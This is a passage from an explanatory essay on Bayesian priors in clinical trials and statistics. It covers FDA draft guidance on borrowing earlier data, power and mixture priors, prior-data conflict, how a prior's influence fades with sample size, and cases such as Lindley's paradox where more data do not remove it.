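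The FDA suggests basing minimally informative priors on plausible changes in the outcome and on the variability in previous studies, but it recommends no single default prior. It also allows sceptical priors, which assign low probability to very large benefits. A sponsor might use one if several closely related drugs had already failed.

### The FDA's procedure for earlier trials

Defaults leave out most of what researchers have learnt about a particular drug. The FDA finalised guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010, four years after the draft (*Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, 2011). In 2022 it promised the industry a similar document for drugs (*Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, Undark, 2026). A draft of the drug guidance appeared on 12 January 2026 (Ji, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic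 Clinical Trials*, 2026). *bayprior* (2026), a September paper on software for documenting priors, still calls it a draft, and no final version had appeared by late November.

The FDA asks sponsors to begin with all the relevant outside information, including evidence that the drug may not work. Sponsors should set the rules for including studies before they search for them, then list the sources they left out and explain why. Otherwise a sponsor could look at the results first and keep only the favourable ones.

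Judging relevance is harder, because patients in an earlier trial may have been older or less ill, doctors may have measured the outcome differently, and standard care may have improved since. Results from randomised comparisons usually need fewer assumptions than results from a single group of past patients. Records for individual patients are better than published averages, because the analyst can adjust for differences between the groups.

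Borrowing earlier data was easier to justify for Rebyota, because its mid-stage and final-stage trials both compared the same product with a placebo. Borrowing adult data to assess a drug in children requires a stronger assumption. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, the FDA's reviewers decided that the adult results were relevant because type 2 diabetes has a similar underlying biology in adults and children, although it progresses differently. They had to rely on medical knowledge for this conclusion, since no statistical formula could have supplied it.

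Even relevant results may need less than full weight. If the adult evidence alone meets the usual standard for success, using all of it would often determine the conclusion of a children's trial regardless of the children's results. The FDA suggests a prior with a similar centre but more uncertainty.

### Counting earlier patients at a discount

One way to add that uncertainty is the power prior. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on borrowing from earlier data, give the formula

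p(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

where D₀ stands for the earlier data, L is their likelihood, and π₀ is an initial prior, typically a vague one. The discounting factor a₀ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the earlier data have no effect, and at 1 each earlier patient counts as much as a new one.

Suppose 20 of 72 patients responded in an earlier trial of a similar drug. With a flat initial prior and a discounting factor of a₀ = 0.25, these patients count as 5 responders and 13 non-responders, which gives Beta(6,14), the same as the doctor's prior. Other discounting factors lead to different conclusions from the new trial, in which 12 of 20 patients responded.

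| Discounting factor | Prior | Prior effective sample size | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 2 | 59% | 81% |
| 0.1 | Beta(3,6.2) | 9.2 | 51% | 56% |
| 0.25 | Beta(6,14) | 20 | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | Beta(11,27) | 38 | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | Beta(21,53) | 74 | 35% | 0.2% |

The hospital's decision changes at a factor of 0.125, where the posterior is Beta(15.5,15.5), so it will keep the drug if it considers the 72 earlier patients worth fewer than nine of its own.

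The number of imagined patients, α+β for a beta prior, is formally called the prior effective sample size. For a power prior, Chen and colleagues give it as roughly a₀ times the number of earlier patients. That product is 18 here, and the flat initial prior adds the other two. Other definitions give different answers. Comparing variances, for example, makes the doctor's prior worth 24 patients with a 60% response rate, because its variance is 0.010, while an estimate from twenty such patients has a variance of 0.012. The FDA asks sponsors to report the prior effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes, along with its mean and maximum.

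An analyst who doesn't want to fix a₀ can give it its own prior and update it with the new data. With a uniform prior, the mean of a₀ falls from 0.5 to about 0.3 after the 12 responses, and the posterior mean for the response rate is about 46%. The mean of a₀ moves only modestly because one old trial and one new one provide little evidence about how similar such trials usually are.

When there are several earlier trials, the analyst can estimate how much their response rates vary. A hierarchical model treats each trial's rate, including the new one's, as a draw from a common distribution. This limits how much the old data can count. Suppose the rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Even millions of earlier patients would then provide only as much information as about 1/(0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7), or 19, new patients, because they would establish the centre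 of the distribution but not where in it the new trial lies. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the figure would be 76. A handful of trials provides only a rough estimate of this standard deviation, so the prior on it can strongly affect the result. Chen and colleagues advise paying most attention to that prior.

### When the new data disagree with the old

With a Beta(6,14) prior, the doctor expected 6 responders among the twenty patients, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Twelve responded, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the expected number. Prior-data conflict occurs when the data are surprising under the prior predictive distribution, as they are here. A common check is to add up the probabilities of all results that were no more likely than the actual one. Here those results are 0 responders and 12 or more responders, and their combined probability is about 4%.

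The usual posterior barely reflects the disagreement. Its mean of 45% matches neither the prior mean nor the trial's response rate, and its standard deviation is 0.078, only slightly more than the 0.072 it would have been if 6 patients had responded, in perfect agreement with the prior. The check doesn't explain the conflict. The doctor may have been too pessimistic, the trial may have enrolled unusual patients, or the result may have been luck. The flat prior can never fail the check, because it gives each of the 21 possible results the same probability.

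A mixture prior allows for conflict in advance. The analyst might give equal weight to the doctor's prior and the flat one:

p(θ) = 0.5 × Beta(6,14) + 0.5 × Beta(1,1)

Bayes' rule updates each part and shifts weight towards the better predictor. The doctor's prior gave exactly 12 responders a probability of 1.83%, and the flat prior gave it 1/21, or 4.76%. The new weight on the informative part is

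(0.5 × 1.83) / (0.5 × 1.83 + 0.5 × 4.76) = 0.28

The posterior is therefore 28% Beta(18,22) and 72% Beta(13,9). Its mean is 0.28 × 0.45 + 0.72 × 0.59, or about 0.55, and the probability that the drug helps more than half of patients is 66%.

| Responders out of 20 | Weight left on the doctor's prior | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, doctor's prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 30% | 30% |
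| 12 | 0.28 | 55% | 45% |
| 18 | 0.001 | 86% | 60% |

The FDA calls this dynamic discounting, because the amount of borrowing falls as the old and new data diverge. With a fixed discount, the analysis would borrow as much after 18 responses as after 6.

The FDA interprets the starting weight on the informative part as the probability that the earlier information applies to the new trial. If the analyst sets it at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probability that the drug helps more than half of patients drops to 48%, and the hospital rejects the drug. The decision changes at a starting weight of about 0.77, and few people could say with confidence whether earlier evidence has a 70% or an 80% chance of applying. The width of the vague part can matter too. For a parameter with no upper limit, a wider vague part gives every plausible result a lower probability, which leaves more weight on the informative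 part. Bayes factors are sensitive to width for the same reason.

### Convenient priors

An optimistic prior makes it easier for a trial to succeed. Suppose a trial of twenty patients succeeds if the posterior probability of a response rate above 50% is at least 95%. With a flat prior, 14 patients must respond, and a drug that works in exactly half of patients has a 6% chance of success. With the optimistic doctor's Beta(14,6) prior, 12 responses are enough, and the same drug has a 25% chance of success.

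Regulators have traditionally controlled the type I error rate, which is how often a trial would succeed if the drug had no effect. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek pointed out in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026) that the FDA no longer insists on this control when the prior is informative. The FDA considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that contains evidence of an effect by assuming there is none. Gelman and colleagues see the logic but worry that sponsors could bring in optimistic assumptions through a favourable prior. They propose that sponsors state the prior clearly and that readers be able to assess its influence on the result.

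In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, Oke (2026) recommends that analysts justify informative priors in detail from published research, not from a single expert's opinion or a philosophical argument. The prior should contain a realistic amount of information given the background data. Oke also recommends reporting an analysis without the informative prior and treating the Bayesian result as a supplement to a conventional one. The FDA also asks for results under alternative priors.

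Oke also recommends translating the prior into data that the analyst could add to the study, and examining the source of those data as critically as the study itself. For the doctor's prior, this means asking where the twenty imagined patients come from. If they represent the 72 real patients in the earlier trial, given reduced weight, a critic can check how that trial chose its patients and measured their response. There is much less to check if they represent only a general impression of similar drugs.

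In *Bayesian estimation with informative priors is indistinguishable from data falsification*, the psychologist Miguel García-Pérez (2019) argues that using an informative prior is formally equivalent to falsifying data. The arithmetic is right, since a Beta(6,14) prior for a response rate gives the same posterior as a flat prior plus 5 invented responders and 13 invented non-responders. But falsification involves deception, and an analyst who publishes the prior deceives nobody. García-Pérez also defines an informative prior as one that doesn't treat all parameter values as equally probable, and whether a prior meets that definition depends on the parameter's scale. A prior that is flat for the response rate is informative about the log odds, so by this standard some falsification is unavoidable. The charge is fairest when an analyst presents a prior as evidence but can't say where its information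 came from.

### Which studies count

Data from real earlier patients can still mislead. Companies usually run a final-stage trial only after an encouraging mid-stage one, so the mid-stage estimates that lead to further trials tend to be too high. Under the normal prior with standard deviation s, an estimate two standard errors above zero corresponds to a true effect of only one standard error on average. A power prior with a flat starting point doesn't correct for this, because it makes the earlier estimate less certain without moving it towards zero. To correct the estimate, the analyst needs a prior for the earlier study as well.

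An automated literature search still involves choosing which studies to use. *Distribird* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to find papers, extract values and rate their relevance before fitting a prior. For one property of soil, it read 69 papers, kept nine values and dropped six as less relevant. Across 24 parameters, its priors were about as accurate on average as those from a single prompt to a language model. Its main advantage is that it records what it kept and dropped, so a reader can dispute the choice.

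The FDA suggests that sponsors may sometimes use formal expert elicitation to decide how much to borrow from earlier data. Experts would then have to judge how many new patients the 72 earlier ones should count as. Nobody can observe that number, and it may be harder to estimate than the response rate.

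## How the prior's influence falls as data accumulate

As a new trial grows, it matters less how many of its patients an earlier trial is worth. A prior worth 20 patients is still worth 20 after the new trial has enrolled 2,000, but the new data then have 100 times the prior's weight.

### A weighted average

The arithmetic is simplest when everything is normal. Suppose a trial measures how far a drug lowers blood pressure. Patients' results vary around the average effect θ with a known standard deviation σ, and n patients have an average result of ȳ. The prior for θ is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

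p(θ | y) ∝ exp[−(θ−m)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−n(θ−ȳ)²/(2σ²)]

Both exponents are quadratic in θ, so their sum is quadratic too, and the posterior is another normal curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is the value of θ at which

(θ−m)/τ² + n(θ−ȳ)/σ² = 0

Solving for θ, with k standing for σ²/τ², gives

posterior mean = [k/(n+k)] × m + [n/(n+k)] × ȳ

The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the prior mean and the data mean. The prior mean's weight is k/(n+k), so k is the prior's effective sample size. The posterior variance is σ²/(n+k), the same as if the analyst had started from a flat prior and observed k extra patients.

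Suppose individual falls in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the prior for the average fall has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Then k, the number of patients whose data carry as much weight as the prior, is 100/4, or 25. If the patients' average fall is 9, the estimate is 7 after 25 patients and 8.2 after 100. The prior's weight drops to 1% at 2,475 patients.

The same formula holds for a response rate with a beta prior, where k is α+β. So k is 20 for the doctor's Beta(6,14) and 2 for the colleague's flat prior. The table shows what happens if 60% of patients keep responding as the trial grows.

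| Patients | Posterior mean, doctor's prior | Posterior mean, flat prior | Difference | Posterior standard deviation, flat prior | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.591 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 1.37 |
| 200 | 0.573 | 0.599 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 0.5997 | 0.6000 | 0.0003 | 0.0035 | 0.08 |

The hospital's two analyses disagree only early on. When 24 of 40 patients have responded, the doctor's posterior is Beta(30,30), which gives even odds that the drug helps more than half of patients. Beyond that point, both analyses favour keeping the drug.

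### Why the difference stops mattering

In the lower rows of the table, each tenfold increase in patients cuts the difference between the estimates about tenfold but the standard deviation only about threefold. The prior shifts the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so the shift becomes small even relative to the standard deviation.

This holds for any smooth prior that has some density near the true value. A large dataset leaves only a narrow range of plausible values, over which the logarithm of the prior is nearly a straight line. If that line has slope s, the prior moves the peak of the posterior by about sσ²/n. For Beta(6,14) at a response rate of 60%, the slope is 5/0.6 − 13/0.4, or about −24, and σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With 2,000 patients, the shift is −0.003, as in the table.

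The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes the argument exact and extends it from the estimate to the whole posterior. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate from the data alone, with variance 1/(n × I), where I is the Fisher information in one observation. For the response rate, that is a normal curve centred on the observed share of responders with variance θ(1−θ)/n. The prior appears nowhere in it. *Bayes Procedures*, a textbook chapter on the theorem, proves it under these conditions:

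- The observations are independent draws from one of the distributions in the model.
- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and their true values are not on the edge of the allowed range.
- The probabilities of the data change smoothly with the parameters, and a small change in any of them alters those probabilities.
- Enough data can distinguish the true values from any others a given distance away.
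- The prior has a continuous density that is above zero around the true values.

The chapter calls these conditions remarkably weak, though each of them can fail in practice.

Under the same conditions, Bayesian credible intervals come to behave like frequentist confidence intervals. When the true rate is 60%, the doctor's 95% intervals contain it about 60% of the time in trials of 20 patients, about 89% with 200 patients, and about 94% with 2,000. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* accepts this result but objects that a subjective prior gives correct coverage only in the limit of infinite data.

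The statistician R. A. Fisher drew a stronger conclusion in 1934. If large samples make the prior irrelevant, he argued, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Leonard Savage answered him in a 1959 lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Savage thought that whatever objectivity science has comes from opinions converging as evidence accumulates. But he stressed that opinions converge at different speeds, so no amount of data brings every possible opinion into agreement. Someone with a Beta(600,1400) prior, for example, would still estimate the response rate at 45% after 2,000 patients.

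### Checking the sample at hand

An analyst can't tell from a theorem about ever-larger samples whether 200 patients are enough. Edwards, Lindman and Savage addressed that problem in 1963 with the principle of stable estimation, which gives conditions for replacing a person's actual prior with a flat one. The analyst first finds a region that holds nearly all the flat-prior posterior probability. The actual prior must be nearly level inside that region, and its density outside must not be enormously higher than inside.

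These conditions limit the error. Suppose that, under the flat-prior posterior, the odds that the parameter lies outside the region are α to 1. Suppose also that the actual prior's density stays between φ and (1+β)φ inside the region and never exceeds γφ outside it. Then, for any range of values within the region, the posterior probability under the actual prior is at least the flat-prior posterior probability divided by 1+β+αγ, and at most that probability multiplied by (1+β)(1+α).

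Suppose a third doctor has a Beta(2,2) prior, which peaks gently at 50%, and 120 of 200 patients respond. With a flat prior, the posterior puts 99.6% of its probability on response rates between 50% and 70%. The density of Beta(2,2) falls by only 16% across that region and is no higher outside it than at its lower edge. Replacing the flat prior with the doctor's can therefore raise or lower the posterior probability of any range inside the region by a factor of at most about 1.2. If that probability is 10% under the flat prior, it is between 8.4% and 12% under the doctor's. The analyst can confirm this without knowing the prior's exact shape, as long as the doctor agrees that its density varies by no more than 16% across the region and is no higher outside it.

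The first doctor's Beta(6,14) fails the test, because its density falls about 140-fold between 50% and 70%. Even with 2,000 patients, when nearly all the posterior probability lies between 56% and 64%, the prior density falls sevenfold across that range. Estimates can agree well before the probabilities of less likely values do. At this sample size, the two posterior means differ by just 0.003, but the probability that the response rate exceeds 62% is 1.7% under the doctor's prior and 3.3% under the flat one.

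The same reasoning applies to an elicited prior that is only roughly right. Smith and Rigat distinguish the prior an analyst uses from the "genuine" prior that elicitation would have produced with enough time and skill. They derive conditions under which the two posteriors are close in large samples. In the stable-estimation argument, the ratio of the genuine prior to the one in use has to be nearly constant over the region that the data favour. Errors in the prior's shape elsewhere then do little harm, unless the genuine prior is vastly higher there. The trouble experts have with tails therefore matters less, provided that the data don't favour the tail.

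### When two people's forecasts merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a precise form to Savage's point about converging opinions. They considered two people who start with different priors and watch the same sequence of events. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, summarise the condition for agreement as a shared view of which events are possible, meaning that any event with zero probability for one person must have zero probability for the other. Each person then assigns probability 1 to the two sets of forecasts of the entire future merging.

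In the theorem, disagreement is the largest gap between the probabilities the two people assign to any future event. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, applies the theorem to a coin. A sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior expects heads 11% of the time, and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior expects heads 89% of the time. The simulated coin has a 65% chance of coming up heads.

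After 600 flips, the two people's forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event, such as the long-run share of heads exceeding a particular value, has fallen from 99 points to 23. The lecture's approximation for this gap is 5.85/√n, so it would take about 14,000 flips to bring it down to 5 points. Small differences in the estimate matter more for questions about the exact long-run share than for the next flip, because the remaining uncertainty about that share is small too.

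Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only that each person is certain, by their own probabilities, that they will come to agree, and those probabilities may be wrong. The sceptic's and the optimist's priors are smooth curves, which give zero probability to any single value, including a long-run share of exactly 65%. As the QuantEcon lecture points out, the theorem therefore doesn't cover this coin. The two people still come to agree because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

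In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that doesn't assume that either forecaster's probabilities are correct. Either the forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. In Vovk's game-theoretic approach, a forecaster is discredited when someone betting at that forecaster's odds could make unlimited money while risking only a fixed stake.

People can also agree more easily about the next event than about the whole future. Someone who knows that the coin's probability is exactly 65% is certain of a long-run share to which the sceptic gives zero probability, so the two people's beliefs will never merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. But the sceptic's forecast for the next flip approaches 65%. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker standard, which requires forecasts of the near future to be close at almost all times, and finds many cases that meet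 it but not Blackwell and Dubins's. The weaker standard is usually enough for a doctor treating the next patient.

### When a wrong prior still helps

Even a wrong prior can improve the estimate while it still has weight. An estimate based only on the data is correct on average but varies from sample to sample. The prior reduces that variation but pulls the estimate towards a wrong value.

Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, counts both effects. Suppose the centre of a normal prior is a distance δ from the truth. Its weight is k/(n+k), so it shifts the estimate by kδ/(n+k) on average. The data mean has variance σ²/n and weight n/(n+k), which contributes a variance of nσ²/(n+k)². The mean squared error is therefore

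(k²δ² + nσ²) / (n+k)²

With a flat prior it is σ²/n. Setting one against the other and substituting σ²/τ² for k gives a simple rule, which Zou and Liu use in their study of priors from language models. The informative prior does at least as well as the flat one while

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If δ is less than about 1.4 times τ, the left side is negative and the prior helps at every sample size. A prior centred further from the truth helps only up to n = σ²/(δ² − 2τ²). With σ = 1, τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, the truth is two prior standard deviations from the centre, and the limit is 12.5 observations.

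| Observations | Mean squared error, informative prior | Mean squared error, flat prior | Change with informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.200 | −42% |
| 12 | 0.0818 | 0.0833 | −2% |
| 50 | 0.0267 | 0.0200 | +33% |
| 500 | 0.00218 | 0.00200 | +9% |

A poor prior does the most relative harm at 50 observations. With fewer observations, the data are too noisy to do much better than the prior, and with more, they increasingly outweigh it.

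At 12 observations, the informative prior gives slightly better estimates than the flat one, but its 95% credible intervals contain the true value only 71% of the time, because the prior makes them narrower and moves them off centre. The informative prior might therefore be acceptable to an analyst who needs only a point estimate, but not to one who needs a reliable interval.

If the true response rate is 40%, an estimate that uses the doctor's prior improves on the observed share of responders at every sample size. If the true rate is 60%, the prior helps only in trials of up to three patients. The analyst can't use the rule to decide whether to trust a prior, because δ depends on the true value, which is unknown.

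In Zou and Liu's experiments, the benefit of language-model priors often disappeared quickly. On the partly simulated California data, these priors no longer beat a standard prior centred on zero from 35 observations onwards. On a breast cancer dataset, Claude's prior cut the prediction error, measured by log loss, from 0.279 to 0.247 at 20 observations, but the gain had disappeared by 80. A prior centred on zero is harder to beat than a flat one, so the rule's limits don't apply directly.

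### What counts as a large sample

The n in these results is the amount of data about the parameter in question, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in the dataset. If 2,000 patients are divided by sex, five age bands and ten hospitals, the resulting 100 groups average 20 patients each. An analyst who estimates each group's response rate separately is in the situation shown in the first row of the response-rate table, where the choice of prior moved the estimate from 59% to 45%.

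Analysts often use a hierarchical model for small subgroups, as they do for several earlier trials. In the simplest version, as the FDA explains, the estimate for each subgroup is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. The overall result serves as the prior mean, and τ is now the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups. As with earlier trials, the number of subgroups limits how well the data can determine τ, however many patients enrol. The FDA's example, a diabetes trial of liraglutide, had only four subgroups: Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

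*The BUGS Book*, a guide to Bayesian modelling software, says that a vague prior that is nearly level where the likelihood is high will often do for parameters of main interest, such as regression coefficients. For parameters that describe secondary structure, such as the variation between groups, there is often too little data for a vague prior to be adequate.

When events are rare, the prior's influence depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. If none of 2,000 patients has a serious side effect, the estimated risk is 0.05% with the flat prior and 0.025% with Jeffreys' prior. The estimates still differ by a factor of about two, as they did with 20 patients and no events. In QuantEcon's simulations of the sceptic and the optimist, opinions merged most slowly for coins that came up heads less than 0.4% of the time. After 4 heads in 2,000 flips, the sceptic would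 put the probability of heads at 0.25% and the optimist at 0.60%. That gap is trivial for someone betting on the next flip, but if these were estimates of the risk of a fatal side effect, they would imply 2,500 and 6,000 deaths among a million people taking the drug.

Even in a large trial, the prior can affect decisions made before most of the data are in. The FDA warns that an early interim analysis, a planned look at the results before the trial is complete, makes the sample "effectively small" and the conclusions more sensitive to the prior. Suppose a trial of 400 patients will stop for lack of promise if, after the first 20, the probability that the drug helps more than half of patients is below 30%. If 12 of those 20 respond, that probability is 26% under the doctor's prior and 81% under the flat one. Under the doctor's prior, the trial stops, and the remaining 380 patients, whose results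 might have corrected the prior, never enrol. Trial designers can use this sensitivity deliberately. The FDA notes that a sceptical prior can counterbalance chance highs in early results, so stopping early for success requires stronger evidence.

The amount of data needed also depends on the decision. At a steady 60% response rate, the doctor's analysis favours keeping the drug once the trial passes 40 patients. At 51%, it takes more than 400, because the observed rate is so close to the hospital's threshold that even a slight influence from the prior can put the estimate on the other side.

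## Where more data do not remove the prior

A large enough trial would have settled every disagreement so far between the doctor and the colleague. In other problems, more data reduce the prior's influence only up to a point, or not at all, because a condition of the convergence theorems fails. A better prior solves some of these problems, but others require a different kind of data. For models with very many unknowns, statisticians still disagree about whether the available fixes are Bayesian in substance or only in form.

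### Values the prior rules out

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a value with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. Suppose a doctor is certain that the drug can't help more than half of patients and spreads the prior evenly over response rates from 0 to 50%. If 1,200 of 2,000 patients then respond, the posterior concentrates just below 50%, with 95% of its probability between 49.6% and 50%. Enrolling more patients only makes the doctor more certain of the wrong answer. The experts in the 2014 SHELF workshop took a similar risk when they accepted a curve that ruled out all but the smallest falls in illness.

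The usual remedy is to give some prior probability to everything that could be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. Suppose the doctor keeps 99% of the probability on the original prior and puts 1% on a flat prior over the whole range. If the response rate stays at 60%, the flat prior's share grows from 1% to about two-thirds after 200 patients and 95% after 300.

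Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, use the same device to show that two priors can be almost identical before the trial and still give permanently different answers after it. The doctor's two priors never differ by more than one percentage point in the probability of any event, yet one leads to the truth with enough data and the other never does.

### Effects and biases that the data cannot separate

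Suppose the patients in the blood pressure trial know that they are taking the drug, and this changes their readings by an unknown amount b. The average reading then equals the drug's effect θ, plus b, plus random noise. With a flat prior on θ and a normal prior on b with mean 0 and standard deviation ω, the uncertainties add:

posterior variance of θ = σ²/n + ω²

Adding patients shrinks only the first term. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and ω is 2 mmHg, the posterior standard deviation is 2.8 mmHg after 25 patients and 2.2 mmHg after 100, and it never falls below 2 mmHg.

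An informative prior on the effect also keeps its influence. The earlier prior for this drug had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the average fall settles at 9, the estimate settles at 7, because the extra 4 mmHg could equally well come from a better drug or from the bias. If bias were ruled out, the estimate would settle at 9. A wrong prior on b also can't be detected from the data, since an effect of 9 with no bias would produce the same readings as an effect of 3 with a bias of 6.

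Missing outcomes cause the same problem. Suppose 2,000 patients enrol, 500 drop out before anyone records their result, and 900 of the remaining 1,500 respond. The overall response rate could be anything from 45%, if none of the dropouts responded, to 70%, if all of them did. With a flat prior on the dropouts' response rate, the overall estimate is 57.5% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, about as uncertain as an estimate from a trial of 46 patients with no dropouts. A trial ten times larger with the same share of dropouts would hardly reduce that standard deviation.

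A Bayesian can reply that this is the correct answer. An analyst who leaves b out of the model has in effect given it a prior fixed at zero, and one who ignores the dropouts has assumed that dropouts respond like everyone else. Their intervals are narrow because of these assumptions. Narrowing the intervals without such assumptions requires different data, such as a trial in which patients don't know what they are taking, or a follow-up of some of the dropouts.

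### Many people in few groups

To isolate the effect of having few groups, suppose each group has so many patients that its true effect is known exactly. Let s be the standard deviation of these effects. The analyst wants to estimate τ, the standard deviation in the wider population of groups. The table shows 95% credible intervals for τ, as multiples of s, under two priors that analysts might choose to express ignorance.

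| Groups | Prior flat on the logarithm of τ | Prior flat on τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 0.64 to 7.7 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 0.70 to 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 0.84 to 1.26 |

The choice between two "uninformative" priors doubles the upper limit when there are only four groups, such as the regions in the liraglutide trial, even with unlimited patients in each. The choice makes almost no difference with fifty groups.

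In practice, the group effects are also uncertain, which makes the variation between them harder to estimate. Gelman discussed a well-known example in a 2006 paper on priors for this variation. Eight American schools had coached students for a college admissions test, and the estimated effects ran from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. These data are compatible both with identical true effects and with true effects that vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the first case, the best estimate for every school is about 8 points. In the second, the estimate for the school with the 28-point gain is about 14.

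Many analysts at the time used an inverse-gamma distribution as a default prior for the variance, because it looked uninformative. Gelman showed that on these data it pushed τ strongly towards zero, which pulled the schools' estimates together. A flat prior on τ worked reasonably well for all eight schools, but with only three of them it left too much probability on very large differences. He recommended a weakly informative prior in such cases. The analyst can base it on real knowledge, since few people would believe that coaching effects typically differ by hundreds of points. Methods without priors have the same problem, because they also have to estimate τ from only a few groups.

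### Bayes factors and Lindley's paradox

A smooth prior gives zero probability to any single value, so an analyst who wants to test whether an effect is exactly zero has to treat zero as a separate model. The null model says that θ = 0. The alternative gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If n observations have standard deviation σ, the null predicts an average result with variance σ²/n, while the alternative predicts one with variance τ² + σ²/n. Dividing the first density by the second at the observed average gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null:

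B = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(σ² + nτ²)]

where z is the number of standard errors between the observed average and zero.

Suppose 100 observations with σ = 1 have an average of 0.2, so z is 2. The last column of the table applies when the two models were equally probable at the start.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Estimate of θ under the alternative | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null |
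|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.150 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.198 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.200 | 13.5 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 135 | 99% |

Widening the prior from 1 to 10 changes the estimate by 1% and the Bayes factor almost tenfold. The posterior depends on the prior's shape only near the values that the data support, where both priors are nearly flat. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior's height there. A wider prior puts more of its probability on huge effects, which leaves less for the values that the data support. With an infinitely wide prior, the Bayes factor favours the null whatever the data are.

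The first row shows the prior width most favourable to the alternative, and even there the odds against the null are only about 2.2 to 1. A standard significance test would reject the null at the 5% level, because noise alone produces a z of 2 or more in either direction 4.6% of the time.

The conflict grows with the sample size. In the formula, n and τ appear only in the product nτ², so multiplying the number of observations by 100 has the same effect as making the prior ten times wider. If z stays at 2 and τ at 1, the Bayes factor for the null is 13.5 with 10,000 observations and 135 with a million, yet the significance test rejects the null both times. This conflict is called Lindley's paradox, after Lindley's 1957 paper on it. With a million observations, a z of 2 means an estimated effect of 0.002, and the alternative gave an effect within 0.004 of zero only a 0.3% chance. The Bayes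 factor favors the null because the alternative with τ = 1 fits the data much worse, although the null also fits them poorly.

More data do eventually identify the right model. If the true effect is 0.2, then z is about 6.3 after 1,000 observations, and the odds against the null are about 15 million to 1 with τ = 1 and 1.5 million to 1 with τ = 10. The tenfold ratio between them never goes away, but by then it doesn't change the conclusion. Prior width matters most in borderline cases, which fits the finding of Stefan and colleagues that changing the prior seldom reversed the conclusion drawn from a Bayes factor.

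Defenders of Bayes factors can justify their sensitivity to the prior only when the prior expresses a prediction. If somebody really predicted effects of around 10 and the result was 0.2, that prediction should count against them. Gelman and Yao accept Bayes factors when the models are truly distinct possibilities, such as whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime. They object to using them to decide whether a regression needs another coefficient, because analysts often choose a wide prior there to avoid making a prediction. They write that knowing the units should at least fix the prior's width to within a factor of ten, but that smaller errors accumulate in models with many parameters. If the priors on ten coefficients are each twice as wide as they should be, the Bayes factor can shift about a thousandfold. Gelman and Yao prefer stacking, which weights models by how well they predict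 and doesn't assume that one of them is true.

### Priors over whole curves

Cromwell's rule is enough for data to override the prior when a model has a few parameters, but it can fail when the unknown is a whole distribution. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman constructed a prior over all distributions of a count (0, 1, 2 and so on) that gave every region of possibilities a positive probability. In an example of such a prior in *Bayesian Brittleness* (Sullivan, 2015), the data come from a distribution in which a quarter of the counts are zero, but the posterior converges on one in which three-quarters are zero. An analyst could see the mistake by looking at the data, but updating never corrects it.

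More data can fail to remove the prior's influence because two distributions can agree closely on common outcomes but differ greatly on rare ones. If a distribution gives a rare outcome almost no probability, a single occurrence can outweigh many outcomes that it predicts well. A prior can therefore put probability near the truth in the ordinary sense but almost none on distributions that keep predicting well. A theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965 gives a stricter condition, which is that the prior must give positive probability to the distributions within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. This divergence heavily penalises distributions that give rare outcomes far too little probability.

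Freedman and Persi Diaconis later found that inconsistency also affects less contrived problems, such as locating the centre of a symmetrical distribution whose shape is unknown. According to Sullivan, the priors that cause it have small measure but are topologically generic, so whether they count as rare or typical depends on the mathematical definition used.

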